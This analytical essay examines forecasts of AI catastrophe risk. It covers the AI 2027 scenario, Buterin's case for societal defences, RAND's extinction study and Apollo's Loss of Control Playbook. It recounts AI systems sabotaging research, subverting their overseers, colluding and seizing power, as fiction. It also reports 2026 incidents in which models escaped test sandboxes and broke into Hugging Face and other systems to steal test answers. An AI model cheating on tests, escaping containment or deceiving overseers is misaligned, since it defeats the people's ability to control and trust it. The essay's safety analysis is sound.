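Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many stages usually gives an estimate that is too low, a mistake he calls the multiple stage fallacy. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance of getting through all six was about 2%, and he won it. One success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky gives three reasons why the method tends to produce low estimates.

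Forecasters often fail to take the earlier stages as given when they estimate a later one. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Forecasters can make the same mistake with survival stories. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, each of four stories has an 80% chance of working. In the other, where AI is far harder to control and people cooperate badly, each has a 20% chance. Each story starts with a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four failure rates gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. The true chance is 20.6%, the average of 0.16% in the first world and 41% in the second. A careful forecaster would treat each failure as evidence for the worse world, and would give the stories successive success rates of 50%, 32%, 24% and 21%.

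People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If an outcome has six stages that each have a 95% chance, its true probability is 74%. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% would estimate 26%. Finally, a chain of stages may leave out other routes to the same outcome.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Cappelen and colleagues cite, separates a trigger from a vulnerability. It multiplies six probabilities to get a risk of about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The fourth is the probability that misaligned AI systems seek power in damaging ways (65%), and the fifth is the probability that this grows until it disempowers all of humanity (40%). Because the two are separate, someone who thinks society is sturdier than Carlsmith does can lower the 40% without changing the other probabilities.

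Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to check each conditional probability, but not a reason to avoid multiplying them. If the conditional probabilities are right and the list of routes is complete, the product is right. Errors can also make the estimate too high. If a disaster needs two independent events that each have a 1% chance, its true probability is 0.01%, but a forecaster who never goes below 5% for either event will estimate 0.25%, which is 25 times too high.

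### A forecaster who changed the method

A forecaster's choice of method can affect an estimate more than everything the forecaster learns about AI. In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum considered 11 claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon, any one of which would rule out doom if true. The writer multiplied the chances that each was false and got a 37.5% chance of doom, which the writer called the inside view. The writer thought this was far too high and reduced it to 3.38% because past predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and the officials and developers who knew most weren't raising the alarm.

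A year later the inside view had risen to 42.2% and the overall estimate to 17.4%. Most of the 14-point overall increase came from a change in method. The writer had dropped two of the three reasons for a reduction and kept only the superforecasters' view, giving 60% weight to their 0.88% risk of catastrophe by 2050 and 40% to the inside view. The new method would have given 15.5% with the old inside view, so new evidence explains only about two points of the increase.

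The overall estimate also depends on the averaging method. The writer averaged the probabilities, but many forecasters average the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme estimates more influence. With the same weights, that method gives about 5%. The writer calls the choice largely arbitrary.

One of the 11 claims, that people will be able to identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over if one emerges, is close to a statement about vulnerability. During the year, the writer raised the probability of this claim to 30% because recent AI incidents had prompted companies and officials to respond. The overall figure still rose fivefold despite this greater confidence in society's ability to cope.

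### How to divide an estimate with less distortion

Yudkowsky's first complaint suggests a simple change to the question "how likely is oversight to work?" A researcher can ask forecasters to suppose that attempts at a ban have failed and that extremely powerful AI has turned out misaligned, and should also ask them what that world probably looks like. Forecasters who have just described rushed companies and quarrelling governments are less likely to answer as if the earlier failures had never happened.

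Forecasters should also look for other routes at each stage. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to Google's safety plan of April 2025, which depends on at least eight conditions. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the plan has a 43% chance of working. But one of the conditions can be met in several ways, for example if developers succeed in aligning the AI that helps with later safety work, or if misalignment is easy to spot. Three independent routes, each with a 50% chance, would give that condition an 88% chance. To avoid favouring one answer, a panel should look as hard for extra routes to disaster as for extra routes to survival. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an "other survival stories" term, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will underestimate such a term unless they try to list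 examples.

Comparing the parts with a direct estimate of the whole also helps. If the alignment fan's direct answer is 10% and the product is 21.6%, at least one number has to change. If the other three stories stay as they are, oversight would have to work 72% of the time instead of 40% to bring the product down to 10%. The forecaster can then ask whether 72% is believable, which is easier to judge than whether humanity has a 10% or a 22% chance of destruction.

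A researcher could also measure how much the question format matters by randomly dividing a panel into three groups. All three would estimate the risk of each *AI 2040* plan, but one group would first list ways humanity could be destroyed, and another would first list ways it could survive. If every group rated Plan D nearly three times as risky as Plan A, as in Lifland's figures, a government could put some trust in the comparison even if the groups' absolute estimates were far apart.

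## The AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over whether defences stand still

*AI 2040* was a sequel to a darker and better-known story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), with which it shares several co-authors. In *AI 2027*, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to build superintelligence. The story has one ending in which a small group of people keeps control of AI and another in which AI kills everyone. Most critics attacked the dates, but one complained that in the worse ending the leading AI system becomes vastly more powerful while society's defences hardly change.

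### Two endings and one vote

In the story, OpenBrain's researchers find circumstantial evidence in September 2027 that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that could reveal its real goals. OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is only two months behind. After a leak to the *New York Times*, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

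In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they trust it with more and more, including weapons and factories. By the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, replace themselves with a joint system called Consensus-1 under cover of a peace treaty. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread silently to almost everyone before Consensus-1 sets them off with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

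In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from sharing a memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down. Its replacement speeds up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold, but people can read its reasoning and use what they learn to build trustworthy successors. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, and it obeys the committee.

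| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Who checks the AI | Mostly other AI systems, which Agent-5 subverts | An enlarged team of human researchers |
| Other leading American developers | Hardly mentioned | Merged into OpenBrain |
| Race with China | Continues until a treaty in 2029 | Continues until a treaty in 2028 |
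| Factories and armed forces | Rely more and more on AI | Rely more and more on AI |
| New defences against pandemics | None described | None described |

Only two committee members would have to change their votes to turn one ending into the other. The trigger, an AI system acting against its operators, has already happened in both. The endings differ in a precondition, the committee's willingness to stop on ambiguous evidence. The means of stopping are the same. Before the vote, officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Even in the race ending, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off at the end of 2027, but they don't because by then they trust it.

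Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised some of this. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They have also narrowed OpenBrain's lead. In *AI 2027*, its competitors trail it by three to nine months. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two strong rivals trail it by only one month, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The team's *AI 2040* recommends, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, that companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret.

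### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the complaint about defences in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects slower progress than the story describes, but accepts its dates and its misaligned AI for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. In the same story, people can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a world that capable could also protect itself far better than ours can. In the terms of the first section, Kokotajlo and colleagues hold society's defences roughly fixed, so the attacker's growing strength pushes vulnerability towards 1.

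Buterin starts with the biological attack that ends the race scenario. He suggests that better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut airborne transmission fourfold. Tests that run in the background and tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, within Buterin's rough range of 10 to 20. Constant sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a pathogen to spread worldwide unnoticed.

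Buterin writes that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others on average if nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut lowers that to between 0.7 and 1, about low enough for outbreaks to die out, but a tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading. His claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of his range. An AI system could also design a more contagious pathogen.

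At today's pace, nobody could install all these defences by 2030. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can fit lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. He concedes that his biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). He also expects a biological war with AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do. But he thinks a high chance of partial failure could deter an attack by an AI that already has a strong position to lose. That may be too hopeful about Consensus-1, which already waits unusually long to be sure of winning. Better defences might only make it wait longer, although that would give people more time to discover its plans.

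Buterin names three preconditions for these defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public debate so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He thinks the first precondition may or may not hold, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. Pessimists often assume the other two cannot be met, so he argues at length that each can.

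Buterin believes that defenders will eventually beat hackers. A superintelligent bug finder would do great damage while only attackers had it, but once everybody has one, developers can find the bugs before they release their software. He expects flaws to persist where people can't say precisely what they want a program to do, and in code where security isn't critical. He argues that neither exception applies to attackers taking over a system that keeps people alive. He also cites a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool. His better argument is that if millions of superintelligent copies can't write code without holes that allow such takeovers, superintelligence is much less powerful than Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose.

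The challenge is weaker than it seems, because Kokotajlo and colleagues don't deny that defenders may win eventually. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, they cite theoretical work that they read as predicting AI progress will eventually favour cyberdefence. In the slowdown ending, American hackers slow DeepCent's research by 25%, and later by 40%, but never shut it down. The dispute over computer security is therefore mainly about what happens in the years before defenders catch up, and who has the best tools then.

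Buterin wants people to have AI systems on their own devices that are loyal to them and defend them against persuasion. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early example. Getting everyone to use such systems would take too long, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. This defence fits the AI 2027 scenario less well than the others. Agent-5 wins officials over with useful advice and ordinary lobbying, so a loyal assistant would have to notice what the advice leaves out. Kokotajlo and colleagues think their plot would work even if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical professional.

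Buterin points out that all these arguments get stronger if superintelligence comes later. He considers its arrival less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong and answered it point by point. He denies that the cures for cancer and ageing contradict the rest of the story. He imagines the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that misaligned AI systems from OpenBrain and DeepCent develop nearly all the new technology. In this scenario, the friendly second-strongest AI that Buterin expects to install the air filters either doesn't exist or isn't on humanity's side.

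A misaligned AI could also sabotage the defences people ask it for. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might catch this. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and count it as evidence against the AI if its list lacked a brilliant idea the experts had found. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could run an impressive range of defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and that staff would never agree on whether this was suspicious. When Lukas Finnveden argued that pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect, Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if all the staff distrusted their AI. Whether technical defences get built therefore depends on the same precondition as the committee's vote, which is people's readiness to act on weak evidence.

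Kokotajlo also disagrees with Buterin about which kinds of defence would help. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", since a hostile AI could turn a system of universal surveillance to its own use. Kokotajlo also favours hardening targets where it is feasible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. Even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hackers, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He agrees that hardening could prevent a sudden, total defeat, but he thinks that to prevent defeat altogether, the most powerful AI systems at any given time must be trustworthy.

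Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Buterin's essay when he joined the discussion, questioned the general hope that defensive AI will keep pace. Some people have developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down experiments that make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next threat. These examples are a reason to doubt that people would install Buterin's measures in time, though they don't show that the measures wouldn't work. This doubt is strongest for rare disasters, because nobody gets regular practice at stopping them.

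### The case that resilience is irrelevant

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so they can't choose what goals a superintelligence ends up with. Almost any goals, they argue, would give it reasons to take the resources people live on and to prevent people from stopping it. They don't claim to know how it would win, just as someone playing chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. On this view, blocking every attack people can think of provides little safety, because the attack that succeeds will probably be one nobody thought of.

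In January 2026, a research project asked David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, about resilience. He objected to the whole subject because the questions seemed to assume people would still exist (Krueger, 2026). He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless society changes course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He calls resilience efforts "meaningless if humanity goes extinct", so he wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. He allows that other measures may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level, which is a weaker claim than the book's title makes.

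A hypothetical example shows why the argument matters to a forecaster. Suppose the trigger is the arrival of a superintelligence with destructive goals, its probability is 40%, and vulnerability is 0.99. The chance of catastrophe is then 39.6%. If an enormous programme of air filters and secure software lowered vulnerability to 0.95, the chance would still be 38%. Halving the chance that anyone builds such a system would instead reduce it to 19.8%.

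But this conclusion requires near-certainty about vulnerability. Someone might give Yudkowsky and Soares an 80% chance of being right, and think that if they are wrong, defences could cut vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1. Defences would then lower that person's estimate of overall risk from about 36% to 32%.

The comparison with chess is also incomplete because both players start with the same pieces. The best program would lose to any competent player if it began with only a king and a pawn. A superintelligence in a data centre begins with no factories or soldiers of its own and depends on people for its electricity. The comparison's main assumption is that intelligence can make up for these disadvantages.

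### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied what an AI would need in order to wipe people out. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they took the trigger, an AI trying to cause extinction, as given and asked only whether people were vulnerable enough for it to succeed. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

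They examined three methods. Nuclear weapons failed because, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't cover all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Pathogens came closer, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to get to communities that had isolated themselves.

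Heating the planet was the clearest threat. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team called this "a true extinction threat" that might falsify their hypothesis, though they couldn't see how AI would be instrumental in it. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, such as by releasing a less deadly pathogen and firing nuclear weapons at the surviving cities.

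RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. If it lacked that last ability, a deadly pandemic would soon shut down the power stations and data centres it depends on.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI obtains all four. Agent-4's goals are incompatible with human survival, Agent-5 gains control of the factories and armed forces by persuasion, and the robot economy can keep Consensus-1 running after everyone is dead. Drones kill people in bunkers and on submarines, the sort of survivors RAND's team counted on. The two accounts give the same requirements for extinction but differ on how hard they are to meet. In the story, people meet most of them for the AI.

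The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND's team asked the wrong question. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) points out that conquerors rarely kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million. An AI that had taken control by similar means could cause human extinction later, at any pace. It might not need much violence to take control, since it could spread false beliefs, or steal money and hire people.

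This is a good objection to using RAND's findings as evidence about takeover. Human adaptability makes it hard to kill the last survivors, but it does much less to stop a government from surrendering. The Dutch example is less convincing as evidence that conquest is easy, because a German army was already in the country when the bombs fell. An AI would need an equivalent force, or people willing to act for it, and both take time to gather.

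### How far behind the defenders would be

Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be too large for friendly AI systems to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the fastest period of progress. At least one of them would also need an AI loyal to people, and he expects that making it loyal would take more than three extra months.

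In the AI 2027 scenario, AI is speeding up research into better algorithms about 50-fold by September 2027. At that rate, a rival one month behind the leader is about four years behind in ordinary research time, and a rival six months behind is 25 years behind. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect each line of research to reach diminishing returns. If the leader runs into a limit, a rival one month behind reaches it a month later, and the gap closes unless the leader has meanwhile found a new approach or sabotaged the rival.

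Davidson also argued that a six-month lag is less worrying because attackers and defenders both need years to build physical things. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes about 30 months later, so a friendly AI six months behind would have about two years to put up sensors and filters. That time helps only if the friendly AI is free to act, and in Kokotajlo's version nobody independent is left to build one.

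Several competing AI systems may not help if all of them are misaligned. Finnveden thinks they could work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, as the American and Chinese systems do in the race ending. Davidson replied that any one of them could betray the others to people for a reward, and that people can back their promises with laws and courts. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough or could tell which AI was telling the truth. Experiments on whether AI systems inform on one another could provide some evidence, but only about systems much weaker than those in the scenario.

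### Warning time and the Hugging Face break-in

An AI attack in 2026 tested real defences on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reports that AI models OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own testing until days later.

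In this report's terms, a trigger occurred and society contained it. The case supports Buterin's view that defenders can notice and stop an AI attack without help from the AI's developer. It also partly answers Yudkowsky, since Hugging Face had its monitoring in place before it was needed. Defences may well keep up better in computer security than in biology, because companies face hackers constantly and so have reason to prepare, while nobody routinely faces engineered pandemics.

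The case is less reassuring about developers, because the victim noticed what the AI was doing before its developer did, and the slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain noticing what its own AI is doing. The incident seems to have worked as a minor warning shot. Fortune links it to widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies, which asked for neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown.

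One contained break-in is weak evidence of how vulnerable society is to a superintelligence. These models were trying to cheat on a test, whereas the misaligned systems in the race ending hide their intentions for more than two years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. People will also hear mostly about the attacks that defenders catch, so a growing list of contained incidents could make society look safer than it is.

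### Whether every site has to hold

An AI trying to escape its operators needs only one weak point. If it can try 100 computer systems and each has a 99% chance of keeping it out, it has a 63% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the chances are independent. But an AI trying to kill everyone has to succeed everywhere. If 100 isolated communities each have a 5% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all of them die is 0.6%, under the same assumption.

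RAND's confidence in scattered survivors depends on this second kind of calculation, but the result changes once the AI is in control and can search again. If each search has an independent 95% chance of finding each community still hidden, the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% after one search to 78% after two and 99% after three. Survivors might learn to hide better, but the Existential Risk Observatory is right that an AI with no rivals would have no reason to hurry.

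Buterin's defences are meant to work before that point. They can succeed even if some computers or cities fall, as long as a breach in one place doesn't open the rest and enough independent places survive to fight back. In his reply about France, Kokotajlo argues that surviving the first strike isn't enough if the attacker has a much larger army. Protecting some sites can therefore prevent a quick defeat, but whether it prevents a slow one depends on how much of the world's industry and weaponry the AI runs when the fighting starts.

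## The Loss of Control Playbook: vulnerability first, then a catalyst

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI wins largely because people have put it in charge of factories and weapons before they find out what it wants. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes the same order in general terms. First, society enters a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get without human help, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Then a catalyst triggers the loss of control. Stix and colleagues compare the state of vulnerability to a bomb with its wires and explosives in place, and the catalyst to the spark.

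The catalyst is always a malfunction. It may be misalignment, in which the AI system's goals differ from what people intended. It may also be what The Loss of Control Playbook calls a pure malfunction, a failure with no wrong goal behind it. For example, when users asked OpenAI's early language models about a certain rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

The Playbook separates preconditions from triggers more explicitly than any of the forecasts discussed so far, because its state of vulnerability is a precondition and its catalyst is a trigger. But this state is narrower than the vulnerability v in the two-factor formula. It covers what AI systems can reach and do, but not how many days of fuel the hospitals hold. The Playbook also treats the state as either present or absent, and v is by definition close to 1 when it is present, while most real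 defences would fail only some of the time.

### Three degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues read 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 of these, including *AI 2027*, were concrete enough for them to estimate what the disaster would cost. They used the estimates to define three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Where it begins | Scenarios |
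|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | No minimum | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, containable with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | About $1.4 billion in losses | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

Stix and colleagues got the $1.4 billion threshold by adjusting a figure from a 2011 American government assessment for inflation. In that assessment, a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The threshold is far below the $100 billion that counted as catastrophic in the MIT study, so society could suffer many bounded losses of control without a catastrophe by that study's definition. Deviations, such as when an AI system deleted a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing, don't count as loss of control.

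The Loss of Control Playbook was meant to plot severity against persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. Because it uses the same cost estimate for both, every scenario lies on a diagonal line, and the chart has no place for harm that is mild but impossible to stop. The paper also leaves out human disempowerment, so its scheme doesn't cover a scenario where people gradually hand over so much control that they can't take it back, without any malfunction.

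### Limiting what AI systems can reach

Experts don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore advise governments to start with three things outside the system. The first is its deployment context, meaning its task and setting. A military system that transcribes old documents is much less worrying than one that helps choose targets. The second is its affordances, the resources it can reach, such as an email server. The third is its permissions, or what it may do with those resources. A system might have access to a social media site and permission to read it, but not to post.

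The Loss of Control Playbook recommends giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires, and checking whether a failure could spread through connected systems. It would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. It notes that a malfunction is likely to do more damage in a high-stakes setting, though it isn't necessarily more likely to happen there. The proposed limits therefore work mostly by lowering v, not by making triggers rarer.

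### The argument that a catalyst is inevitable

Stix and colleagues doubt that these limits will last. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, including in ways that help them escape control.
2. Companies and governments that give such systems more sensitive work and wider access will gain an advantage over those that hold back, so the limits will erode.
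3. Society will therefore enter the state of vulnerability, either because people grant the access or because an AI system obtains it for itself.
4. In that state, one malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control.
5. Nobody can rule out a malfunction. Researchers may never solve misalignment, and even if they do, nobody knows about some pure malfunctions until they happen.
6. Each change to a system, or to what it can reach, brings a new chance of failure. In their words, "every deployment is a roll of the dice".
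7. Loss of control will therefore come eventually, unless people hold the state of vulnerability in permanent suspension through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans.

The fourth and fifth steps rely on different malfunctions. A pure malfunction seems the hardest catalyst to rule out, but it is also the least likely to end in extinction. A faulty AI system could black out a region, but according to RAND's team, an AI could kill everyone only if it were trying to. A system that is merely broken may therefore not destroy humanity even with access that would let a misaligned system do so. So the argument is fairly strong for bounded loss of control, but for strict loss of control it depends on misalignment staying unsolved.

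The third step also makes the precondition and the trigger harder to separate. If an AI system takes access that nobody meant it to have, it is probably misaligned already. In that case the catalyst, misalignment, comes first and creates the state of vulnerability, so a forecaster can't treat r and v as independent.

Stix and colleagues are also inconsistent about suspension. They define a suspended loss of control as one that will eventually happen, but recommend keeping it suspended forever. They seem to mean that people should behave as if disaster were on its way, because nobody can prove it isn't. That is a sensible rule for engineers, but it isn't evidence that the disaster will happen.

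### What "eventually" requires

The yearly chance of losing control can stay above zero forever without the total chance approaching 100%. Suppose the chance is 2% in the first year after society enters the state of vulnerability, and that the years are independent. If it stays at 2% a year, the total reaches 64% after 50 years and keeps rising towards 100%. If it falls by a tenth each year, to 1.8%, then 1.62% and so on, the total never passes about 18%.

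The total chance of loss of control approaches 100% only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. Even then, it may take a very long time. If the chance is 2% in the first year, 2%/2 in the second, 2%/3 in the third and so on, loss of control is eventually certain, but the total takes more than 600 trillion years to reach 50%.

So the argument needs the yearly chance to stay level or fall slowly. Showing that nobody can rule out a malfunction is not enough. The second and sixth steps give the best support for this, since competition adds new deployments and each one brings its own risk. Suppose the risk from each deployment falls by 10% a year while the number of risky deployments grows by 10%. The yearly chance then falls by only about 1% a year, and the cumulative chance reaches 55% after 50 years and eventually 87%. If the number of risky deployments grows by more than about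 11% a year, the yearly chance rises and loss of control becomes certain in the long run.

However, people learn from failures. Stix and colleagues say that people can know how to avoid some malfunctions only after they have happened, which is also a reason to expect fewer repeats. They call some deviations possible "canaries in the coal mine". The yearly chance will fall if developers fix the causes of small failures faster than they find new uses for AI, but the Playbook offers no data on which happens faster.

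The Loss of Control Playbook offers no probabilities either, as Stix and colleagues say. To turn their model into a forecast, a panel would need to estimate the chance that society enters the state of vulnerability, how often catalysts then occur, and how often safeguards fail to stop one. Suppose the chance of entering the state by 2035 is 70%, a serious catalyst then occurs every five years on average, and safeguards fail to stop 5% of catalysts. The chance of losing control by 2050 would be about 10%. If safeguards failed to stop 1% of catalysts instead, it would be about 2%.

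### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to see their full abilities. According to OpenAI, the models escaped a test environment built to isolate them from the internet and also broke into some of its own systems. OpenAI calls their actions unintended. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) dates Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in to 16 July and OpenAI's admission to 21 July.

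A catalyst was clearly present, since Stix and colleagues had already used cheating on a test as an example of people failing to direct an AI system reliably. Part of the precondition was also present, because the models could break into a technology company and had obtained internet access that nobody had meant to give them. Gaining access this way is the AI-led route in the third step. But Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so in Apollo's scheme it was a deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion.

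It is harder to say why it went no further. The models may have lacked the ability or access to do harm that people would struggle to contain, which would mean the precondition was incomplete. Or they may have stopped because their goal was only to get the test answers, which would mean the catalyst was mild. We can't tell which from the outcome alone, because nobody saw what the same models would have done with a larger goal.

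The test conditions also matter. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, a means of suspension existed but wasn't running where the catalyst occurred. OpenAI's AI agents had also failed in smaller ways beforehand. In May, they communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they caused an outage on an internal system. These failures look like the canaries that Stix and colleagues describe, but they didn't prevent the larger failure. That is some evidence against expecting the yearly chance to fall quickly.

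One safeguard hindered the defenders. Willison reports that when Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own machines. Filters that make attacks rarer can also make each attack harder to contain, unless defenders have another model ready.

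Anthropic found similar failures when it checked its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but people had accidentally given them access by setting up the test wrongly.

Anthropic found three of the four cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The rate is low, but as in the dice comparison, a developer that runs this many tests should expect a few failures. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no other case as severe.

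Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In Apollo's terms, the security failure is a precondition and the alignment problems are catalysts. Fixing either the security failure or the alignment problems might have prevented the incidents.

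The same page mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorized actions. It had the affordance for those actions but not the permission. A permission limits an AI system only if something other than the system enforces it.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

A developer can have a low risk of catastrophe because its models aren't yet capable enough, because they are well behaved or because its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives all three reasons. Three of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop most other misaligned behaviour before it caused a catastrophe. The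 first claim concerns the precondition, the second the catalyst and the third suspension.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess in October that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". On that view, the precondition was missing at Anthropic, and the catalyst may or may not have been present. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

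Limited ability is the least durable of the three reasons and shows signs of weakening. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of this risk from very low in February to low in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also summarizes METR's finding that AI abilities have been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

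Counting incidents would give little warning of the change. Suppose AI systems misbehave seriously four times a year and each incident has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, because the systems are too weak to do more. The yearly risk is 0.04%. If more capable systems still misbehave four times a year but each incident has a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 19%.

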